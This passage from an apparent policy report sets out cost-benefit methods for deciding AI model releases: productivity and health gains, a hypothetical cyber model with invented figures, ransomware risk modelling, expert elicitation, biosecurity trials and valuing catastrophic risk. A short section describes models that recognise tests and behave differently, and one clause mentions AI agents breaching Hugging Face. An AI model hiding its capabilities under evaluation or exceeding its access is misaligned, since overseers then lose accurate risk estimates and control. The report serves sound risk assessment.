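National statistics may eventually settle some of this. The economist Alex Imas had thought that AI's gains were not yet visible in US data, but he changed his view in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the figures. He still considered the question open, and national productivity can rise for many reasons besides AI.

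Even a reliable national figure would cover all AI over many years, but an advisory body needs to estimate the effect of having one model six months sooner. It can still use the national figure as a check, because the benefits claimed for successive models should not add up to more than the plausible gain from AI as a whole.

### Health, science and new products

Adding up medical gains in money requires putting a price on health, which many people would dispute. Assessors can postpone that step by measuring the gains in healthy life-years. A year in full health counts as one, and a year with an illness or disability counts as less, depending on its severity. Assessors can then compare a treatment that extends life with one that prevents blindness.

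The Indian programme that used AI to screen over 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease shows how much work lies between a deployment and an estimate in this unit. The number of people screened is known. All the other figures in this example are invented:

1. Of the 600,000 people, 5 per cent have disease that threatens their sight, which makes 30,000.
2. Existing services would have found half of them anyway, so AI screening adds 15,000.
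3. Of these, 60 per cent receive treatment, or 9,000.
4. Treatment prevents blindness in one in five, or 1,800.
5. Each of them avoids ten years of blindness. If a year without sight counts as 0.8 of a healthy year, each gains two healthy life-years, for a total of 3,600.

If only 20 per cent received treatment, the total would fall to 1,200, even with the same number of people screened and the same AI accuracy. Estimating AI's contribution to health therefore requires data from clinics as well as developers.

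The benefits of using AI in research are even harder to estimate. Making a task cheaper raises output once, but better research could raise growth year after year. An extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth adds about 1 per cent to output after ten years and about 5 per cent after fifty, so a small effect can outweigh a large one-off saving if it lasts. Aghion and Bunel leave this growth effect out of their estimates because they consider its size and timing too uncertain. They point to GNoME, an AI system that proposes new materials. Scientists still have to test those materials in the laboratory, much as programmers have to review code. The 60 per cent saving in literature screening that the UN Panel reported likewise does not mean that new drugs will reach patients 60 per cent sooner.

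When AI contributes to a discovery, the benefit is usually that the discovery arrives earlier. If a drug would give patients 50,000 healthy life-years every year and AI brings it forward by two years, the gain is 100,000 healthy life-years. Crediting AI with the drug's entire benefit would assume that nobody would ever have discovered it without AI.

New products raise a similar difficulty, because GDP records what people pay and a product that did not exist last year has no earlier price to compare with. Brynjolfsson describes methods that fill the gap with a reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy the product. Economists can estimate that price once people have had a chance to buy the product, but the decision whether to release it comes earlier. Some of the most valuable uses may also be ones nobody has thought of yet. An assessment that leaves them out because they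 have no number treats their value as zero, which is probably a bad estimate.

### Counting each gain once

The methods overlap most for people who use AI at work. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 48.6 per cent of respondents did, and using AI for work raised the typical valuation by about $9 a month. A programmer who would want $200 to give up AI may be thinking partly of the evenings of work it saves her. A study of her company would count the same help as extra output, and an economy-wide forecast would count it again.

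Using only one method would avoid double counting but miss some of the gains. GDP, for example, leaves out most of the value of a free chatbot that helps someone plan a holiday or understand a letter from the tax office. It is better to measure each kind of use with one method, such as workplace data for paid work and surveys for private use. The surveys would then have to ask people to value only their private use. Health benefits can also be counted twice. If a patient keeps her sight and therefore her job, the advisory body can count both her healthy years and her additional output, as long as the value it puts on a healthy year does not include earnings.

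When cybersecurity defenders use the new model to close a security hole, the attacks they prevent could count as a benefit or as a reduction in harm. In the running case, preventing an attack counts as a benefit if it would have happened with existing tools, and as a reduction in the harm from releasing the model if only the new model makes it possible.

### The benefit side of the running case

The invented figures for the hypothetical model now become more detailed and replace the small totals in the opening example. Each is the gain over existing tools, in billions of dollars a month:

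| Source of benefit | General access | Vetted defenders only |
|---|---|---|
| Work other than security, after tool and review costs | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Private use | 2.0 | 0 |
| Repairs that prevent attacks with existing tools | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Total | 10.0 | 4.0 |

Vetted defenders provide nearly all the benefit from repairs because they include the companies that maintain the most widely used software. They also use the model for some of their other work. Option B, which gives only vetted defenders access for six months, therefore keeps 40 per cent of the value of general access.

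The rival's model reaches everyone after six months, so the options differ only in what happens before then. In that time, general release (option A) produces $60 billion of benefits, option B produces $24 billion, and withholding the model (option C) produces none. Relative to A, the loss is $36 billion under B and $60 billion under C. In general, the loss is the length of the restriction × the monthly value of general access × the share of that value that people lose.

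The calculation uses the same $10 billion for every month, but people need time to learn a new tool. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gains were still growing nine months after developers started using AI. A delay postpones these more productive later months as well as the first ones. Users who start six months late remain behind until they have learned everything the tool can offer, or until something better replaces it. If they do learn everything, the total loss is about six months at the higher, later rate, so $10 billion should be the value of a month with experienced users. The loss would be smaller if people could learn most of the same skills on older models.

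A real estimate would be a range. If general access were worth between $5 billion and $15 billion a month, B would forgo between $18 billion and $54 billion, and C between $30 billion and $90 billion. US users' surplus from all AI tools was about $15 billion a month in July 2026, so an advisory body that credited a single model with an additional $10 billion a month should look for double counting before publishing the figure. However, the US surveys leave out other countries and most of the gains to firms.

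The share of benefits kept under B deserves as much attention as the monthly value, because governments and the developer can change that share. If they vetted more organisations and raised it from 40 to 60 per cent, the benefits forgone under B would fall from $36 billion to $24 billion. Wider access might also let in more attackers.

If rivals joined in and kept similar models from the public for 18 months, the loss would rise to $108 billion for B and $180 billion for C, at the same monthly rate. These sums count a dollar equally whoever receives it, and they exclude anything people might lose if restrictions also delayed much more advanced AI.

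For the original six months, option B is better than general release only if it prevents more than $36 billion of harm. Option C would have to prevent $24 billion more harm than B to be better than B.

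## Estimating the probability and size of harms

Most of the harm that option B would prevent would come from attacks that have not happened yet, so nobody can look up its size. An advisory body can still break the harm into parts that someone can estimate, then multiply them.

A risk model is a chain of steps from an AI capability to a harm, with a probability or quantity at each step. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into building scenarios and estimating how likely and how damaging each one is. It treats a capability test score as an input to a risk model, whereas developers' safety policies typically go straight from the score to a set of safeguards. Such a policy may well reduce the risk, but nobody can tell by how much without an estimate of the risk itself.

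### Building the model

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method. The assessor chooses scenarios, splits each into factors, estimates the factors without AI, picks tests that indicate what an AI system can do, estimates the factors again for someone who has that system, and combines the estimates.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. One of them is ransomware aimed at small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals steal a company's files, lock the originals and demand payment. For a world without useful AI, they estimate:

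- 10 criminal groups of the type in question
- 200 attacks per group a year
- a 6.4 per cent chance that an attack succeeds
- about $0.8 million of damage per successful attack

Multiplying the four gives about $102 million a year.

The 6.4 per cent comes from multiplying the estimated success rates of the attack's nine steps, which range from 50 to 90 per cent. Even an attacker with an 80 per cent chance at each step would complete all nine only 13 per cent of the time. How much an AI system helps an attacker depends on which step it makes easier. Raising a step's success rate from 90 to 100 per cent increases successful attacks by 11 per cent, while raising it from 50 to 100 per cent doubles them.

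Multiplying the probabilities of each step is correct only if each figure is the chance of passing that step for attackers who have already passed the earlier ones. Suppose two defences each stop half of all attacks. If they fail independently, a quarter of attacks get past both. But if the same badly run companies have set up both defences wrongly, nearly half of attacks get past both.

The $0.8 million is about $650,000 in recovery costs plus $165,000 in ransom, since roughly 30 per cent of victims pay and the average payment is about $550,000. A ransom is a transfer from the victim to the criminal, so an advisory body has to decide whether to count it. If the body gives the criminal's gain no weight, as most people probably would, the full ransom counts as a loss.

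Criminals don't publish accounts, so Murray and colleagues checked whether their figures imply believable incomes. Each group would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms a year, or $210,000 for each of its ten members before costs. If the roughly 3,000 people in this business all earned that much, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted for 2024. Such a check can catch a large error, but two smaller errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

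### From test scores to a range of damage

To add AI to the model, the researchers used two public tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real security holes from programmes that reward people for reporting them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each test. They then asked specialists how likely an attacker would be to get through a given step using an AI system that could solve a particular task but none harder. The answers link test results to probabilities, so when a new AI system comes out, anyone can run the tests and recalculate the risk without consulting the specialists again.

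The link depends on how well the tests match the crime. Murray and colleagues found no suitable test for the social side of an attack. They tied their estimate for ransom negotiations to Cybench because its cryptography puzzles give some idea of how well criminals could lock the files. They acknowledge that neither test fits this step well.

A Bayesian network joins the steps. This is a diagram of which quantities depend on which others, with a probability for each dependency. The test score is at the top, and the chance of success at each step depends on the score and on success at the previous step:

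P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1 | score) × P(step 2 | step 1, score) × … × P(last step | step before it, score)

The number of groups, the number of attacks and the damage per attack also depend on the score.

The specialists gave ranges as well as best guesses because every estimate is uncertain. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws one value for each factor from its range and multiplies the values together. Each round uses only one specialist's ranges, because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others too. Mixing specialists within a round would average out these tendencies and make the final range too narrow.

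For the ransomware scenario, 100,000 rounds gave these results per year, using ranges from simulated experts rather than human ones:

| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, best AI of October 2025 | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attacks per group, best AI of October 2025 | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Total damage, best AI of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
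| Total damage, AI that solves all the test tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

With the best AI of October 2025, the upper end of the range for total damage is about 200 times the lower end. Murray and colleagues compared averages and found that the AI of the time raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The similar figures of $102 million and $103 million can't be compared directly to judge AI's effect, because the first is the product of single best estimates, while the second is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher.

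The estimated risk fell for espionage by the most capable attackers and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. But the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI, and this alone lowers the average when the original range has a long upper tail. An advisory body that attributed the whole fall to AI would therefore be wrong, because part of it comes from how the simulated experts stated their ranges.

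Human experts made estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, the one with small companies. For all nine, the researchers also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as five different specialists. Where both kinds of estimate existed, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Such differences compound when the estimates are multiplied. Halving the number of groups, the attacks per group and the damage per attack, for example, cuts the total to one eighth. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's. This is a good reason not to treat the model's estimates as a replacement for human ones, although it doesn't prove that the humans were right.

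A release decision would also need a different baseline, because Murray and colleagues start from attackers who have no useful AI. Comparing the table's two rows for total damage comes closer to what is needed, since it shows how better AI affects attackers who already have some. The most likely figure nearly doubles, but the two ranges overlap almost entirely.

The estimates could be too high because they leave out defenders' reactions, or too low because they account for extreme losses only crudely. Suppose 999 attacks cost $0.5 million each and one costs $2 billion. The average cost is about $2.5 million, but a random sample of 100 of these attacks has a 90 per cent chance of missing the $2 billion attack, which would give an average of $0.5 million.

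Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but the numbers are still useful for finding out where people disagree. Two specialists may both call a risk "significant" when one expects 12 criminal groups and the other expects 58, and comparing their estimates makes the difference clear. Numerical predictions can also be checked against later data. In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and no effect shows up in the yearly figures, someone can find out why.

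### Getting useful estimates from experts

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists where data are lacking. The cyber study used a version called IDEA, for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each specialist first worked alone and gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two limits. They then met online to discuss their reasons, led by experienced forecasters, and afterwards estimated again alone.

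Specialists make their first estimates independently so that a senior or talkative person cannot influence everyone else's starting number. In the discussion, they can correct misunderstandings and share facts that only one of them knows. The final round is private so that they can change their estimates or keep them without the others watching.

Some mistakes still get through. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI value, apparently having ignored it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The procedure also takes a lot of effort. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each person. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists and nine took part, and those nine may hold different views from the other 34.

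Calibration questions are a better test of experts' accuracy than agreement, because a whole group can be wrong in the same direction. The organisers ask questions whose answers they know or will soon know, and check how often the experts' ranges contain the right answer. If an expert gives 90 per cent ranges for 20 questions, about 18 of the ranges should contain it. If only ten do, the organisers can widen that expert's other ranges or give them less weight. However, calibration questions concern ordinary events, and skill at predicting these may not carry over to a disaster that has never happened.

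### A forecast of biological risk, and a trial

The best-known use of elicitation for a catastrophic AI risk concerns biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments.

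The study also considered safeguards, but in a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median estimate of the risk in that scenario was 1.25 per cent without safeguards and 0.4 per cent with them. The safeguards included protecting models against users who try to trick them into giving forbidden answers, and legally requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. No expert estimated how far these safeguards would reduce the 1.5 per cent risk in the other scenario. The package also assumed that frontier models would remain proprietary, which is doubtful when open models trail by only a few months.

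Taken at face value, the rise in the annual probability of such an epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year (1.2 per cent of 100,000). The safeguards in the other scenario would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. Both figures are minimums because an epidemic could kill far more than 100,000 people. An assessor would still have to decide how to value the deaths.

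The 1.5 per cent estimate assumed that AI had matched the virologists. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk would then be about 1.5 per cent. In a later survey by the same institute, however, the median forecast was again 0.3 per cent. The respondents and the definition of the disaster were somewhat different, so the results do not prove that the experts were inconsistent. They are still a reason to ask experts again when a condition is met, rather than assume that their earlier conditional estimate now applies.

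The later survey accompanied an experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Working without human help, participants had eight weeks to complete tasks that stand in for the process of making a virus.

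On the main outcome, finishing all three core tasks, 4 of 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6, but it is hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase. An advisory body should enter the whole interval in its risk model, because entering "no effect" would claim more than the trial found.

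A larger trial could have narrowed the interval. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed with the internet alone, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is four times as many as took part, and the experiment already required 39 four-hour sessions per person.

Other results in the trial suggest some benefit. In the group with language models, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the group without them. The group with models also got further through most of the procedures. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that success was 1.42 times as likely with the models, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had left the planned one with little statistical power, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Participants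 in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found a much larger effect for work done on screen. Beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). If both studies are right, most people in the laboratory were held back by something other than a lack of written advice, perhaps a lack of practical skill, which takes repeated attempts to learn. A risk model should therefore have separate steps for planning the work and doing it. Applying the fourfold gain to the whole process would contradict the only large trial that tested it from start to finish.

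The laboratory result applies to models from the summer of 2025, now more than a year old, and to beginners who worked alone. A trained biologist might gain more from a model, or might gain nothing because they already know what to do. The risk of catastrophe depends more on the few most capable and determined people than on the average participant, and a trial of 153 volunteers provides little evidence about such people.

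*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the trial's results with predictions by 77 forecasters and experts. The median predictions were that 12 per cent of participants would succeed with the internet alone and 27 per cent with language models. A 27 per cent success rate would have meant that about 21 people in the language-model group finished, but only four did. However, the two predictions imply that people with language models would be about 2.3 times as likely to succeed, and that ratio is within the trial's confidence interval. The trial is therefore better evidence that people overestimated how many beginners would succeed than that they overestimated the relative effect of AI.

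Virologists made the least accurate predictions (30 and 40 per cent), and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, made the most accurate (8 and 16 per cent). The groups were small, so the order may be partly due to chance. Virologists may also forget how difficult their work is for a beginner. In the earlier study, experts expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on a written virology test, and here they overestimated what beginners would achieve with AI in a laboratory. The first error lowers a risk estimate and the second raises it, so an advisory body cannot correct for both by always adjusting experts' estimates in the same direction.

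After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. They also forecast how a repeat of the trial could change their estimates. If 25 per cent succeeded with language models and 5 per cent without, their median would rise to 0.7 per cent.

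Respondents disagreed far more than the medians show. In the first round of this survey, a quarter put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. If three experts gave estimates of 0.005, 0.3 and 1 per cent, the median would be 0.3 per cent and the average 0.44 per cent. If the highest estimate rose to 10 per cent, the median would stay the same but the average would rise to 3.4 per cent. Neither measure is a neutral choice, so an advisory body should publish the individual estimates, without names if necessary. Parry and colleagues also scored the respondents on 12 questions with known outcomes. The 15 who scored best had a slightly lower median risk, 0.18 per cent before the results and 0.10 per cent after them.

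### Harms that nobody has listed

A risk model covers only the scenarios that someone thought of. All nine cyber scenarios start with a human attacker, so they do not cover events like the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. They warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience.

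One proposal is for one team to write detailed disaster scenarios and for insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, to estimate the probability and cost of each. US terrorism insurance already works a little like this. In a 2024 questionnaire, the government asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive material in central Atlanta at a specified time and in specified wind conditions. Such an attack has never happened, but the details allowed insurers to count the buildings and employees in the affected area.

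Suppose, with invented figures, that the types of disaster already seen cost an average of $3 billion a year. Ten other types that have been imagined but not yet seen, each with a yearly probability of 0.1 per cent and a cost of $100 billion, add an expected $1 billion a year. An estimate based on experience alone would omit that $1 billion. Even the combined total of $4 billion excludes the cost of events that nobody has imagined.

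Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, because someone who has spent weeks making a story convincing is badly placed to judge how likely it is. Added detail also makes a story feel more plausible while making it less probable, since every detail has to be true for the whole story to happen. Carpenter and colleagues expect the pricing to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency. But underwriters have no claims data for these events either, so their prices will be expert judgements with the weaknesses described above. Opponents of a technology could also inflate the total by adding overlapping scenarios, unless somebody checked for overlaps.

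### Harms that build up slowly

Dependence on chatbots does not involve an attacker, an attempt or a moment of success. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms like this, and they give labour market disruption as an example of such a harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, describes effects on employment and education as accumulating gradually, and recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment for such harms.

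An assessor can estimate a diffuse harm by multiplying the number of users by the share affected and the average loss to each person affected. Suppose one in 1,000 of a billion users became dependent and, as a result, lost 5 per cent of a healthy year annually. The total would be 50,000 healthy life-years a year. Both rates are invented, and a survey at a single point in time could not supply real ones, because loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more. Researchers would have to follow people over time or compare similar groups who gained access at different dates.

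Dependence on AI can also be mistaken for a benefit. In the US survey, 12 per cent of users would not give up AI for a month in return for $500. Some of them may run a business with AI, and others may be unable to stop talking to a chatbot, but the survey counts the value they place on AI as a benefit in both cases. An assessment that used such surveys to estimate benefits, and left dependence out of the harms because it was hard to measure, would count part of the harm as a benefit.

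Dependence probably matters little for the decision about the cyber model, because people already have plenty of other chatbots. It matters more for rules that apply to all chatbots.

### When a model recognises a test

The UN Panel warns that some AI models may recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. If a model hides what it can do, the risk assessment starts from too low a score, and every probability that depends on that score will be wrong. Running more simulations would not help, because each one would use the same score.

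Tests of behaviour can understate risk when a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model does nothing dangerous in 1,000 trials, a standard rule puts the upper limit of its true rate of dangerous behaviour at about 3 divided by the number of trials, or 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But if the model recognised 900 of the trials as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 provide information about its behaviour elsewhere, and the limit rises to about 3 per cent. The assessor would rarely know which trials to discard.

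A test can also overstate how much a model will help people. In the study of computer-based biology tasks, language models working alone often did better than beginners who used them, so the beginners were not getting the most out of the models. An attacker could therefore get more or less help than the score suggests. An assessor can repeat the analysis with capability levels above and below the measured score and see whether the recommendation changes. After a staged release, the assessor can use records of real use to see which level was closest, if the developer shares them.

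### The harm side of the running case

The hypothetical model needs the same kind of calculation, again with invented figures. The comparison is with attackers who use existing AI tools:

| Factor | Existing tools | General release of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 5,000 | 5,250 |
| Attacks per group a month | 100 | 104 |
| Chance of success | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
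| Damage a month | $20 billion | about $24 billion |

General release (option A) therefore adds about $4 billion a month in expected damage. The three increases are only 5, 4 and 10 per cent, but their effects multiply. The table leaves out repairs that stop attacks made with existing tools, because the benefit estimate already includes them.

The added damage is a small difference between two large numbers, so small changes in the inputs can change it a lot. If the chance of success rose to 2.4 per cent instead of 2.2, the model would add about $6.2 billion in damage a month. If the chance stayed at 2.0 per cent, it would add about $1.8 billion. Many experts would find it hard to say which of these three percentages was right.

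At $4 billion a month, option A causes $24 billion of extra damage in the six months before the rival's model arrives. Option B (vetted defenders only) avoids 75 per cent of this, or $18 billion. The remaining $6 billion comes from stolen logins, dishonest customers and criminals who study the defenders' published fixes to find holes in computers that haven't been updated. Option C (no access) avoids the full $24 billion, as long as no one steals the model from its developer.

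The $18 billion may be too low, because the defenders' repairs last beyond the six months, but it is only half of the $36 billion in benefits that Option B forgoes. Other things equal, the model would have to add $8 billion a month in damage, twice the estimate, for B to be worthwhile on these grounds alone. Option C does worse, avoiding $24 billion of damage but forgoing $60 billion in benefits.

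These figures cover only ordinary damage, the kind of loss that companies and their insurers see every month. They leave out the small chance that someone uses the model to shut down a power grid or a payment system for weeks. Option B would have to prevent another $18 billion of harm from disasters of that kind to match general release.

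## Valuing catastrophic and irreversible losses

A catastrophic cyberattack would cause deaths as well as financial losses, because a power cut that lasts for weeks shuts down hospitals and heating along with businesses. To add those deaths to the financial losses, an advisory body needs to value them in dollars.

Economists use the value of a statistical life to put a price on reducing the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure applies to small changes in risk across many people, not to the certain death of one person.

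To estimate how much people value a lower risk of death, analysts can ask what they would pay for it or look at choices they already make, such as buying bicycle helmets and smoke alarms or accepting dangerous jobs for higher wages. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that US agencies rely mainly on the wage evidence. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

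### What a 1 per cent risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this value to the risk that AI kills everyone. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger fell within the next 10 to 20 years, people might reasonably spend 5 to 10 per cent of their income each year to remove it completely. This calculation leaves out future generations, so it does not depend on any view about them.

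The multiplication extrapolates beyond the evidence, because a 1 per cent risk is a hundred times larger than the risks for which people usually state a price. People also have limited money, so someone who has already given up half their income will be more reluctant to part with the next thousand dollars. Jones therefore builds a model in which each remaining dollar becomes more valuable to people as they spend more on safety.

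The model has a single danger, which arrives after ten years in the baseline case. Spending x lowers the probability of extinction to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α describes how well the spending works. The baseline risk is 1 per cent, and half of it is removable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, taking the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent. Jones finds the level of spending at which another dollar spent on safety is worth as much as another dollar of consumption.

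| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. In 65 per cent of them, the best level of spending was at least 1 per cent of GDP a year. In 33 per cent it was zero, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. The best level would also be zero in the baseline case if spending worked only a fifth as well as assumed.

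However, the baseline result fails Jones's own initial test. A year's GDP costs about $85,000 a person, but the 0.25-point cut in risk that it buys is worth only $25,000 at $10 million a life. Even the first dollars, which reduce risk the most, would each buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The equations seem to measure spending in decades of income but the value of life in years of income, which overstates the return on safety spending tenfold. Measuring both in years lowers the baseline answer from 15.8 per cent of GDP to zero. At a risk of 5 per cent, the median estimate from a survey of AI researchers in Jones's August 2025 slides, the corrected model would support spending about 8 per cent of GDP a year.

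The $100,000 figure is unaffected, since it depends only on the value of a life and the size of the risk. But it is the value of eliminating the risk, and a government has to decide whether to fund a particular measure that may reduce it very little. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that a sudden large increase in funding could increase the risk, because people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of having made it worse. Jones's formula excludes this possibility because in it more spending always reduces risk.

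### Growth against extinction

In an earlier model, published in 2024, Jones examines whether to develop AI at all. AI carries a one-time risk of killing everyone, but if nothing goes wrong, it raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year. Jones reports that the acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people consume more, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion.

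With a coefficient of 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are. Enormous growth is then valuable enough that people would accept a 33 per cent risk of extinction to get it. With a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If the first doubling adds 0.5 units, the next adds 0.25 and the one after that 0.125, so even unlimited growth can't add more than 1 unit in total. The acceptable risk then drops to 2 per cent or less, because people who are already comfortable would rather have more years to enjoy what they own than more goods.

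If AI also halved death rates, even people with a coefficient of 3 would accept a 25 per cent risk, because they would be exchanging one risk of death for another. In this model, it makes no difference to a person whether they die of cancer or because of AI. Many people would disagree, because children, friends and society survive a person's death from cancer but not extinction. An advisory body that used the model should therefore report separately how much of the benefit comes from extra consumption and how much from longer lives.

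A less extreme version of this calculation applies to the hypothetical cyber model. Withholding the model for six months would mostly reduce people's consumption. If a catastrophe killed many people, a body that valued every lost dollar equally would overstate the cost of waiting relative to the deaths, at least in rich countries.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue that the methods governments already use to assess road safety would justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their risk figures for the next century from estimates published by the philosopher Toby Ord: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85 per cent per decade. A catastrophe would kill at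 least five people in nine, so the average American has roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years.

They then assess a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives in expectation among 330 million people.
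2. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and analysts discount it at 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package passes the cost-benefit test, and about 80 per cent of the benefit goes to people already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider a 0.5-point cut in risk more realistic. The benefits would then be over 20 times the costs, using the department's main value for a life and a 3 per cent discount rate. They add that a measure costing $1 trillion for the same 0.1-point cut would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the bill. An international advisory body is well placed to look for such measures.

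The 0.1 figure is the weak point of the estimate. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining a very large number of worlds that fit the available evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This restates the figure without adding evidence for it, though the figure may be right. Their conservative result also depends on how they value life. When they value a healthy year at $100,000 instead, the benefit is about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that US health analysts often cite, the benefit would be about half the cost.

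The case for AI measures in particular is weaker still. The items in the package add up to about $320 billion, of which almost $300 billion is for preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, so the package could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI part achieved nothing. But because the AI part costs so little, by the same arithmetic it would only need to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points to justify its cost.

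Unlike AI measures, pandemic measures can also be justified without forecasting an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1 to 0.8 per cent is therefore worth about $32 billion a year to the country.

### Damage that nobody can undo

The calculations so far treat the decision as a single choice. A government can also wait and learn, and waiting is worth more when a mistake would be permanent. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a new technology that makes many industries more productive but may turn out to cause a disaster, with society learning about the danger over time. According to Jones's summary of the result, delaying adoption can be the best policy if the harm is irreversible.

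When a technology could cause permanent damage, waiting to learn more can be better than adopting it now. In an invented example, a technology would bring $100 billion of benefits but has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that would cause $600 billion of permanent damage. Adopting it now has an expected value of 100 − 0.1 × 600 = $40 billion. Waiting a year would forgo $10 billion of the benefits but reveal any flaw. Society would then adopt the technology only if it had no flaw, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 90 = $81 billion.

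If society could instead withdraw the flawed technology after a net loss of only $60 billion, adopting at once would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 60 = $84 billion, slightly more than waiting. The chance of a flaw is still 10%, so the value changes only because society can now stop the damage.

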